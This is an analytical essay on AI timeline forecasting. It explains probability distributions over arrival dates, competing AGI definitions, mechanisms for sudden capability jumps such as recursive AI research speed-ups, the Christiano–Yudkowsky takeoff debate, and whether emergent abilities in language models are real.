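# Sudden progress in AI and whether not knowing supports any timeline

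## The question and the terms it needs

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability. Governments, companies and researchers plan around timelines, and the published ones differ by decades. Forecasters disagree partly about evidence, such as how fast AI systems are improving and what they still cannot do, and partly about what to conclude from ignorance. Nobody has shown how far present systems are from matching people at most kinds of thinking, and AI abilities have sometimes arrived abruptly. Forecasters draw opposite conclusions from these two facts.

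Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that AI smarter than people would be lethal, draw one such lesson in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They write, "Not knowing when AI is coming is not the same as knowing that it's ..." The logic is sound, but not knowing when AI is coming doesn't show that it is near either.

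Yudkowsky and Soares accept the mirror claim. They direct "nobody knows" both at people who call smarter-than-human AI imminent and at people who put it in the remote future, and they decline to give a date. They compare their position to that of the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. Szilard could make the easy call (the weapon is possible and will matter) but not the hard call (the year). This leaves open whether someone in Szilard's position can say anything useful about the year, even if only as odds.

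AI in December 2026 is much more capable than the chatbots of 2023. The strongest models on the market include OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Anthropic's Fable 5.2. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested the new releases on 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest. On November 20 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). AI also speeds up AI development. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reports in its *Independent Assessment of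 AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up.

### A timeline is a spread of dates

A timeline is better given as a probability distribution than as the single year people usually ask for. The forecaster divides 100% probability among the years, reserving some for "never" if that seems possible. Three figures commonly summarize the distribution. The mode is the single most likely year. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The 80% interval runs from the date by which the event has a 10% chance of having happened to the date by which it has a 90% chance.

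In a symmetrical distribution, the mode and the median are the same. AI forecasts are rarely symmetrical, because an event that may come soon can arrive only a few years early but many decades late. Here is an invented forecast with this kind of skew.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 14% | 24% |
| 2029 | 11% | 35% |
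| 2030 | 9% | 44% |
| 2031 | 7% | 51% |
| 2032 | 5% | 56% |
| 2033–2040 | 20% (2.5% a year) | 76% |
| 2041–2060 | 14% (0.7% a year) | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | |

The mode is 2028, yet the forecaster gives only a 24% chance that the event will have happened by the end of that year. The median falls late in 2031. The 80% interval runs from the end of 2027 to the end of 2060, which is 33 years. Now suppose the forecaster becomes more doubtful about the far future and spreads the 14 points for 2041–2060 over 2041–2080 instead. The mode and the median stay exactly where they were, and the interval grows by twenty years. So one person could answer "2028", "2031" or "some time between 2028 and 2060" without changing a single belief. (An average date would not help, since a forecast that gives "never" some probability doesn't have one.)

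Mixing up these figures has already produced a false news story. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. When the group later released a new forecasting model, several newspapers reported that its best-known member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had pushed back the date. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that the journalists had compared an old mode with the date the new model gives when every input is set to its median, which can differ noticeably from the median of the model's simulations. The inputs were also a colleague's, not Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's median had in fact moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, but readers could not have worked out the size of that change from the headlines.

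### AGI, transformative AI and superintelligence

Most timelines have one of three targets. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Transformative AI is AI that can change the world on the scale of an industrial revolution, whichever abilities produce that change. Superintelligence is AI far beyond people in practically every domain that matters. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) traces this idea from the mathematician I. J. Good's "ultraintelligent machine" of 1965 to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book. Writers often use the three terms interchangeably.

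Even a writer who keeps them apart has to choose among versions of AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, lists eight targets called AGI or something close to it. At one end are systems that do "most economically valuable work" as well as people. Others would have to equal the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task, or automate nearly all of AI research.

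The choice can affect a forecast more than anything the forecaster believes about AI. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for "full automation of labor". A machine that does every task better than people would seem able to do every job, so much of the 69-year gap must come from the wording.

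Sarma and colleagues also separate three stages that a single date can combine: a system with the ability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it; people use it widely; and the effects show up in productivity, jobs or the balance of power. Computer scientists tend to forecast the first stage and economists the third, so a prediction of AGI by 2030 and a prediction of no major effect on labor before 2045 can both be right. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains took two to four decades to appear across the sector. This shows that there can be a gap between the stages, but it is a poor guide to how long the gap will be for AI, because software spreads much faster than electric motors did.

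A careful definition can still leave a trap in the date. The expert panel in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) had an unusually exact target: a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Strictly, the panelists forecast when most of them would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, *if* it happens, a median year of 2050. The condition is easy to lose in quotation. With it removed, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The date with an even chance behind it comes where the conditional probability reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. The panel put 75% at 2065, so that date lies somewhere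 between 2050 and 2065. (The sum is rough, because each input is itself a median over many people.)

Other forecasters give no definition. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027". Benaich grades the previous year's predictions in each new edition, and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), asks how anyone could grade this one. Better evidence about AI would not settle how to grade it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the 2023 dispute over a research team's claim to have seen "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model. Both sides largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether that counted as general intelligence.

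These terms are still useful. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for the hours they will spend inside the cloud, even though no single step takes them into it. The word "inside" is least useful when they are at the edge, and Ord thinks the air is already a bit misty. That is a good reason to quote every forecast with its own definition, especially forecasts of dates only a year or two away.

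### Two things called "sudden"

"Sudden" can describe a jump in the world or a jump in what an observer knows. In the first case, measurements of an ability follow a trend over time, and then the next one lands far above it. The natural way to measure such a jump is by how many years of earlier progress it equals. An observer's knowledge can jump even when the thing observed changes smoothly or does not change at all.

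One clear case is METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on an index that combines many tests of ability. That is roughly two years of progress at the old rate in one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate is uncertain, since other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. If it is right, the rate of progress rose about a year before METR published, which is different from a sudden jump in ability.

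In August, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project had put even odds on a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029, meaning an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Five days after METR's assessment came out, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected that milestone in 2027. They name METR's assessment as the biggest single reason. Even the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance to such a large speed-up from AI by that month. The forecasts could move by a year or more without anything changing at Anthropic that week. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so some people still know things that could move outsiders' forecasts again.

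The Riemann proof has a similar history. On August 12, Howlett told readers of *Scientific American*, in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, that Claude had made progress on a related problem but had not proved the hypothesis itself. Alpöge had the proof a little over three months later. The change will have seemed sudden to those readers but much less so to Alpöge, who had spent months returning to the problem with Claude, according to press accounts cited in Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

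A surprise is primarily evidence about the forecasts of whoever was surprised. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that AI at the level of ChatGPT seemed decades away in 2021, "and then suddenly it arrived". This describes a jump in what people knew. Ability may have jumped too, but only measurements of it from before and after could show that.

### The argument and four conclusions

The reasoning behind "nobody knows, so..." has two premises.

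**Premise 1.** Nobody knows how much more it will take to reach AGI.

**Premise 2.** Progress can be non-linear: equal steps of effort can bring very unequal steps of ability.

Professional AI forecasters concede the first premise even for narrower goals. One such goal is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The AI Futures Project used to forecast its arrival using METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate (usually half the time), measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. A few months earlier, Kokotajlo had cut a personal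 estimate of the required horizon, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one because a new model was so impressive (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). That one model could reduce the estimate by two-thirds shows that nobody has measured the distance to the goal. Not knowing the distance also explains how people can agree about the speed of progress and still differ on dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose timelines differ in large part because they disagree about how much benchmark scores reveal about progress towards human-level AI.

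However, Premise 1 could mean either the modest claim that nobody can state the distance or the extreme claim that no evidence makes any distance more likely than another. The forecasters just mentioned accept the modest claim but reject the extreme one, since they publish probabilities.

Premise 2 allows for sudden slowdowns as well as sudden speed-ups, since both are non-linear. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out the fast case, in which naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the current acceleration compounds. But effort could also suddenly stop paying off. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI research has been through "winters" before and could enter another.

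Both premises could be true in a world where AGI arrives in 2028 and in a world where it arrives in 2090. Whoever gets from them to a view about dates must therefore have added something. People draw four conclusions:

1. *It is far off.* The added assumption is that a goal nobody can see the way to is usually distant. Some people reach the same conclusion by a different road: *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* rests on the broken promises of self-driving cars and on doubts about what benchmarks measure, which are claims to know something.
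2. *It is near.* Here the assumption is that a leap which could come at any time will probably come soon. It gains some appeal from recent misses, since almost everyone underestimated the past 18 months of progress, as Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found. Cotra and Lifland and colleagues do not need it, because they argue from a measured speed-up.
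3. *The spread of dates must be wide.* This takes a rule about belief: a forecaster should give real probability to every date that the evidence leaves open. Ord defends this view in the Forethought essay, with an 80% interval for transformative AI that runs from 3 years to 100.
4. *No number can be given.* The assumption is that probabilities need a firmer basis than anyone has. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to this when they decline to name a year, but declining to name a year is a weaker position than refusing all odds, and someone who holds the weaker one can still accept a wide spread.

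## How steady effort can produce sudden abilities

Equal increases in effort can produce very unequal increases in ability for at least five reasons. Small errors multiply over a long task. A product can be nearly good enough and still useless. AI can speed up the research that improves it, a new method can use hardware built for an old one, and a company can suddenly decide to spend far more. These mechanisms fail under different conditions, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

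### Small errors in long tasks

Suppose a task has n steps, an AI gets each step wrong with probability e, and a single mistake ruins the task. If the errors are independent, the AI completes the task with probability (1 − e)^n. Now suppose engineers halve the error rate every year.

| Year | Error per step | Success on a 100-step task | Success on a 1,000-step task | Task length completed half the time |
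|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 2% | almost 0 | 17 steps |
| 2 | 2% | 13% | almost 0 | 34 steps |
| 3 | 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 4 | 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% | 138 steps |
| 5 | 0.25% | 78% | 8% | 277 steps |

The engineers make the same proportional improvement every year. Yet for a customer with a 100-step task, the AI goes from failing almost every time to succeeding more often than not in three years. A customer with a 1,000-step task sees almost no successes for four years and might reasonably give up. If the halving continues, that customer's success rate rises to 8% in year five, 29% in year six and 54% in year seven.

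The last column comes from setting (1 − e)^n equal to one half, which gives n = ln 2 ÷ −ln(1 − e), or about 0.69/e when e is small. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length. This is METR's time horizon counted in steps instead of hours, and on this measure no year stands out. The same AI looks sudden to someone who follows one fixed task and steady to someone who follows the length of task it can manage. (Part of the argument over emergent abilities in language models is about this choice of measure.)

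The weakest assumption here is probably that errors are independent. If the AI always fails at one particular step, success stays at zero until someone fixes that step, however much the other 99 improve. The jump is then bigger than any in the table. Real workers also catch their own mistakes. An AI that notices and repairs 90% of its errors turns a 4% error rate into an effective 0.4%, which raises success on the 100-step task from 2% to 67% even though it makes errors just as often. The halving also has to continue. If the error rate got stuck at 1%, success on the 100-step task would stay at 37%.

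### Thresholds of usefulness

An ability can improve smoothly while its value stays close to zero and then rises sharply, because its value depends on how it compares with what people already use. For example, DeepMind's AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, only became good enough to start replacing other ways of finding them with its second version, AlphaFold 2. The example comes from a written debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, is the best-known defender of the view that AI progress will be continuous.

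The last unautomated step in a job can create a threshold of this kind. Suppose an AI does its share of the work 1,000 times faster than a person. With 90% of the work automated, the job goes about 10 times faster, because the person's remaining 10% takes up nearly all the time. At 99% it goes 91 times faster, and at 100% it goes 1,000 times faster. The last percentage point multiplies the speed by 11, more than the previous nine points combined.

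Christiano doubts that this will happen often. He thinks that by the time people leave a process completely, they will probably be improving its output only modestly, and that a firm will drop a slow worker early if doing so lowers quality only slightly. The jump is large only if nobody can skip the last human step, for instance because the output is worthless without a reliable check. Yudkowsky replied that this poorly describes how cars replaced horses or how people stopped contributing to top-level Go.

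Passing the best human is another threshold that is easy to mistake for a jump in ability. A small improvement can turn a Go program from a good sparring partner for the world champion into the best player in the world. But Go and chess programs took many years to climb through the range of human players, and a graph of their playing strength need not show anything unusual at the point where they passed the champion.

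Thresholds can also hide progress. Yudkowsky pointed out that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that most of the delay in getting it to patients was bureaucratic, so designing one in an hour would hardly bring it to them any sooner. On this view, an AI could get much better at many things and change very little until it, or the law, removed the main obstacle.

### AI that speeds up AI research

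Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing power. If the software does some of the research that improves it, the speed of improvement depends on S itself. A simple model is

dS/dt = kS^r

where k sets the initial pace and r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. Dividing both sides by S^r and integrating, with S = 1 at the start, gives three kinds of growth:

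- **r < 1:** S = [1 + (1 − r)kt]^(1/(1 − r)). Software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.
- **r = 1:** S = e^(kt). Every doubling takes the same time.
- **r > 1:** S = [1 − (r − 1)kt]^(−1/(r − 1)). Each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at t = 1/((r − 1)k).

Here is what happens if k is 0.693 a year, so that r = 1 means one doubling a year.

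| Software quality | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After 1 year | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| After 2 years | 2.9 | 4.0 | 10.6 |
| After 2.8 years | 3.9 | 7.0 | about 1,100 |

After a year, the three cases are still close enough that a noisy measurement might not distinguish them. Less than two years later, one is hundreds of times ahead of the others.

Nothing real becomes infinite. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect frictions to bend such a curve into an S-shape well before that point. They also think nobody knows where the frictions would start to slow progress, and an S-curve that flattens after a thousandfold improvement would still be sudden for anyone living through it.

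The best-known illustration of a feedback threshold is the nuclear pile that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Yudkowsky (2013) tells the story in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, while warning that uranium is not a model of intelligence. The result depended on how many new neutrons each neutron produced on average. While that figure was below 1, pulling a control rod out a little way made the neutron level rise and then steady. Then Fermi had the rod pulled out another twelve inches, which raised the figure to 1.0006. The neutron level doubled every two minutes and was about 16,000 times higher when the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later. Fermi could predict this because the physics was well understood. Yudkowsky complains that nobody understands the returns to improving AI nearly as well.

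Yudkowsky also gives a simple version of the argument for computer chips. If human researchers double computing speed every 18 months, and the researchers then become programs running on those computers, the next doublings take 18 months, 9 months, 4.5 months and so on, which adds up to 36 months. This corresponds to r = 2 in the equation above. Yudkowsky believed that faster researchers ought to make faster progress, but he did not believe the number.

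#### What sets r

Better AI software can do more research, which raises r, but ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which lowers it. Let E be the total research done so far on AI software, and let d be the number of times software quality, S, doubles when E doubles, so that S = E^d. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, E grows at a rate proportional to S. Then dS/dt is proportional to E^(d − 1) × S, which equals S^(2 − 1/d), so r = 2 − 1/d. If d is 2, r is 1.5 and progress accelerates. If d is 1, r is 1, and if d is two-thirds, r is 0.5.

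Papers on this subject often write r for the quantity called d here, and the dividing line is 1 for both. Eth and Davidson argued in 2025 that d could well be high enough for a software intelligence explosion, a burst of progress in which AI keeps improving AI software without needing more chips. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* builds on their work by modeling how large the initial speed-up would be and how far software could improve before hitting its limits. The evidence is thin. According to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models give a substantial chance that d is above 1, but they are very uncertain and also allow values below 1. The data on research effort are also poor, since a count of papers in one field misses ideas borrowed from another. One reader of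 *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* objected that half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses from five AI company employees.

#### Two bottlenecks

Research needs experiments, and experiments need computing power, so a million AI researchers who share a fixed stock of chips may spend much of their time waiting. If research therefore grows only as S^a, with a below 1, the exponent becomes r = 1 + a − 1/d, and progress accelerates only if d is greater than 1/a. If a is one half, software has to double more than twice for each doubling of research. If only experiments matter, a is zero and progress can never accelerate this way. The usual reply is that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Genewein and colleagues treat gains in algorithmic efficiency as equivalent to a larger stock of hardware, and the actual stock is growing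 as well. This weakens the objection, but nobody has yet done the experiments that would show by how much.

The other bottleneck is work that AI cannot do. If AI handles 90% of the research process and people do the rest at their old speed, research can go at most ten times faster, however good the software gets. In the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano allowed for this by counting only AI that doubles the output of the whole research system, bottlenecks included. The next doubling might then take six months and the one after that three. When Yudkowsky asked what would happen if human gatekeepers came to cause most of the delay, Christiano conceded that the forecast would fail. A bottleneck that holds progress back for years can also make it more sudden once the bottleneck is removed. Christiano thought a very abrupt takeoff likely if people refused to use AI for AI research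 and then one day changed their minds.

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. By that estimate, Anthropic is close to Christiano's first milestone. We can't calculate r from this estimate, because r depends on whether the next doubling comes sooner. Sarma and colleagues call AI's acceleration of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of possible discontinuities, and they want AI companies to track it in a standard way.

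### A new method on old hardware

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argued in 2025 that large language models will never become superintelligent, but that a different learning algorithm, more like the one in the human cortex, eventually will. The brain is the evidence that such an algorithm exists. A fairly small genome specifies its design, and people with that same design invented farming, science and rockets.

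Byrnes expects a jump in abilities because a brain-like system would have to work its way up to understanding, whereas language models acquire a lot of human knowledge early by imitating text. The system might therefore look like a toy until almost every piece was in place. A new method will also struggle to get attention or money until it does something language models can't. Byrnes guesses that once it does, superintelligence would be only 0 to 30 person-years of research away, and at most about two calendar years. *AI 2027* put the comparable gap at millions of person-years. Byrnes also guesses that training would need about a thousandth of the computing power that went into language models in 2022. If so, the chips that companies bought for language models could almost immediately run enormous numbers of copies of the new system.

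Critics reply that an inefficient version of the new method would come first. As soon as it was at all useful, someone would run it on a huge cluster or combine it with language models, which would make progress more gradual. A method with a simple core can also be slow to develop. Thirty pages might be enough to explain the core of a modern language model, but getting from there to today's systems took years.

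Byrnes compares the new method to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. It needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to go far beyond it. One critic estimates that the second stage takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power as the first. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power (hardware, spending and better algorithms combined) grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, the increase would take roughly 18 to 30 months. A developer with idle data centers would not have to wait, which is why the inherited hardware matters so much to this mechanism.

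Another objection is that the brain's algorithm presumably consists of many useful parts, which engineers should benefit from one at a time, because evolution proceeds by small changes that each have to be useful. But engineers who copy a finished design may add the parts in a different order. A steam engine copied piece by piece may not run at all until the last piece goes in.

I find the plainest objection the hardest to answer.

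Byrnes argues that even if a new method takes a lot of work to become useful, the rest of its development would take little, because no plausible bottleneck would stop an already impressive system for long without also having stopped it from becoming impressive. That may be right, but the argument rests partly on nobody having thought of such a bottleneck. The record of the past decade is also some evidence against it, since Genewein and colleagues attribute most gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs.

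Byrnes also expected language models to remain research tools in the same category as search engines, and that forecast has not held up well. Genewein and colleagues' list of recent AI results includes a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Language models may therefore help to find the new method, though Byrnes is mostly concerned with what happens after someone finds it.

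### A sudden rise in spending

Progress can also jump when someone decides to fund it. Go programs improved sharply when DeepMind put a large team on a problem that single programmers and small groups had been working on. Christiano expected playing strength to look much less surprising when plotted against research spending instead of time.

Genewein and colleagues report that investment in AI computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade. If every 2.5-fold increase produces the same gain in ability, a developer who raises spending tenfold in one year gets two and a half years of ordinary progress in that year, and one who raises it a hundredfold gets five years of progress.

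This works only while there is room to spend more. A field that spends a billion dollars a year can increase its spending a hundredfold, but one that spends a trillion can't, because a hundred trillion dollars is most of what the world produces in a year. Christiano thought AGI would come from an industry that had already invested trillions, which would leave little room for a surprise like DeepMind's in Go.

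Progress can also slow suddenly if investment stops growing. Genewein and colleagues multiply 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for better algorithms to get growth of about 11 times a year, which they round down to 10. Without growth in investment, the same calculation would give 4.5, a noticeable slowdown even if researchers had met no scientific obstacle.

### Christiano's case for continuity

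All five mechanisms leave a gap between what people are doing and what they could profitably do. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that competition tends to close such gaps. It's usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something, so somebody will build that version first. If a company can raise enough money to build AI that could take over the world, another company could have raised half as much six months earlier to build less capable AI that would still transform the world, and made enormous profits in the meantime.

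This "slow takeoff" would still be fast by ordinary standards. In Christiano's definition, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, several times the normal rate. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this sort of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. In the 2023 forecast it discusses, Tom Davidson expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

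Yudkowsky's main objection is that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with most of its ideas handled a tenth of its transactions. Chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design but have far less than a tenth of the human effect on the planet. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful, whereas engineers will try to make every version of AI as useful as they can. Yudkowsky accepts this difference but thinks the chimpanzee example still shows that a few changes to a brain can produce a very wide range of abilities.

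Yudkowsky and Christiano both have a point, and they are partly arguing about who bears the burden of proof. Yudkowsky accuses Christiano of treating smooth progress as the default and then showing only that each argument for a jump *might* fail. Someone who took jumps as the default could do the same to every argument for continuity. The chimpanzee case is good evidence that small changes can produce large returns, but one case can't show how often they do. Competition does push toward smooth progress, but only by closing gaps that investors can see.

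The two sides do make different predictions:

| | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| World economy | Output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | Growth stays near its trend until superintelligence abruptly ends the old economy |
| Usefulness of AI | Rises gradually past the human level in each field, doubling in about a year | May jump when a system crosses a threshold, with little impact from its predecessors |
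| AI research | AI speeds up the whole field before it takes over | A prototype may improve itself before people use anything like it widely |
| Investment | Probably trillions of dollars before superintelligence | Investment on that scale looked close to impossible in 2021 |

Christiano's predictions are easier to check. He complained at the time that Yudkowsky accused others of being surprised by events without offering forecasts to compare. Yudkowsky answered that OpenAI's new coding model, Codex, should make various jumps in ability over the years, and asked how Christiano's forecast differed.

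Coding has since progressed mostly as Christiano predicted. In 2021 he called Codex almost useless and expected a series of gradually better coding assistants. By 2026, Genewein and colleagues could cite the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. The growth of investment also fits Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's. The economic prediction is still unresolved, and Yudkowsky could still be proved right. If superintelligence arrived in the next year or two, world output would not have time to double over four years first.

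### Why a mechanism gives no date

Predicting when a jump will happen requires numbers that the mechanism doesn't provide. In the chained-steps table, anyone who knows the number of steps, the error rate and the pace of improvement can work out the year when the AI will start to succeed more than half the time, but nobody knows the equivalent of the number of steps for AGI.

The feedback equation is even more sensitive. With k at 0.693 a year, the formula reaches infinity after 2.9 years if r is 1.5, after 14 years if r is 1.1 and after 144 years if r is 1.01. If r is 1 or less, it never does. Current estimates are compatible with all of these values of r. The years are also counted from when AI takes over the research, and that date is part of what the forecaster wanted to predict.

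People who expect a jump often admit that they don't know when it will come. Byrnes expects the change to take two years at most once it starts, but puts the start "probably 5 to 25 years" away and doesn't rule out earlier or later dates. In 2013, Yudkowsky was confident that an intelligence explosion would happen, but wrote of its timing in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, "I don't know which decade and you don't know either!" The paper cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who forecast when supercomputers would match the computing power of the human brain. They did so in 2008, several years earlier than he had forecast, but human-level AI did not arrive with them. Yudkowsky added that even "I don't know" has to correspond to some spread of probability over the decades. His median estimate was 45 years earlier than the researcher Carl Shulman's, and both had very wide intervals.

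## Whether abilities in language models really appear suddenly

Much of the evidence for sudden abilities comes from comparing language models of different sizes, measured by their number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. On a graph, performance stays close to guessing as models grow and then climbs steeply. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* collects examples, mostly from two large sets of tests.

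The standard example is arithmetic. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 models 2,000 addition problems of each kind, along with some solved examples.

| Parameters | Two-digit sums correct | Three-digit sums correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.9% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80% |

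Memorization doesn't explain the results. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit problems and found only 17. The models' mistakes also often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that they were calculating the answers.

These figures are less clear evidence of a jump than they look. OpenAI tested no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the rise from 8% to 80% covers a 13-fold increase in size, and the table doesn't show how steep it was in between. The step from 6.7 to 13 billion is better evidence, because a model about twice the size got nine times as many three-digit sums right.

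Wei and colleagues also discuss Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell apart the different meanings of a word. Given one solved example, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Its developers thought the model's design might be the problem and suggested trying a different one. Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters and the same basic design, later beat chance, so the earlier failures had not shown that the approach couldn't work. But there were also dozens of tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance. Wei and colleagues call these tasks prime candidates for future emergence, and some of them may have been, but scores that stay at chance don't show whether the next model will succeed or no model ever will.

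(Some scientists dislike the word "emergent" here. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, point out that in the study of complex systems it means that a system has a new and simpler description, as when engineers describe water as a fluid without tracking its molecules. Nothing sudden has to happen. That seems right, but a jump is equally hard to forecast under another name.)

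### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of the reported jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. For example, the sum of 556 and 497 is 1,053. A test that accepts only the exact answer gives zero to both a model that answers 1,052 and a model that answers 7, even though the first is nearly right and the second is far off.

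Five hypothetical models each have to produce a four-digit answer. Each is 20 percentage points more accurate on a single digit than the one before, and errors in different digits are independent. A model's chance of a perfect answer is then its single-digit accuracy raised to the fourth power, as with the chained steps earlier.

| Model | Chance of getting each digit right | Average digits right, out of 4 | Chance of a perfect answer |
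|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 0.6 | 0.05% |
| B | 35% | 1.4 | 1.5% |
| C | 55% | 2.2 | 9% |
| D | 75% | 3.0 | 32% |
| E | 95% | 3.8 | 81% |

The third column rises in equal steps, while the last appears to show an emergent ability. A short test makes the effect stronger. On a test of 100 questions, model A would almost certainly score zero and model B would score zero about one time in five, so a researcher could easily conclude that neither could add at all.

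Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models. When they kept the models' answers but scored them by how many corrections each needed, the jumps became smooth improvements. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that had supplied many of the claimed examples, and found possible emergence under at most 5 of its 39 preferred ways of scoring. Finally, they produced a jump themselves, using simple image-reconstruction networks whose errors shrank smoothly with size. When they counted only the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, they got a curve like those in the papers on emergence.

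Scoring probably explains most of the GPT-3 jump and may not explain all of it. If we treat every three-digit sum as having a four-digit answer and work backward from the scores in the first table, the models would have gotten each digit right 29%, 31%, 54% and 95% of the time. This is a much gentler rise than from 0.75% to 80%. It still has a bend, since making the model two and a half times larger added 2 points and the next doubling added 23. I wouldn't put much weight on the bend, because the calculation is crude. A missed carry can spoil several digits at once, and GPT-3 doesn't process numbers digit by digit.

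The objection also helps forecasters less than it first appears to. A smooth measure is useful only if someone chooses it in advance and knows what value corresponds to success. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that on six BIG-Bench tasks the models assigned more probability to the right answers well before their scores rose, but this did not let them predict when the scores would rise. The strict score is also the one that matters for many purposes, such as accounting, where a four-digit total with one wrong digit is unusable.

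Schaeffer and colleagues limited their doubts to the examples published so far and wrote that language models might well have real emergent abilities.

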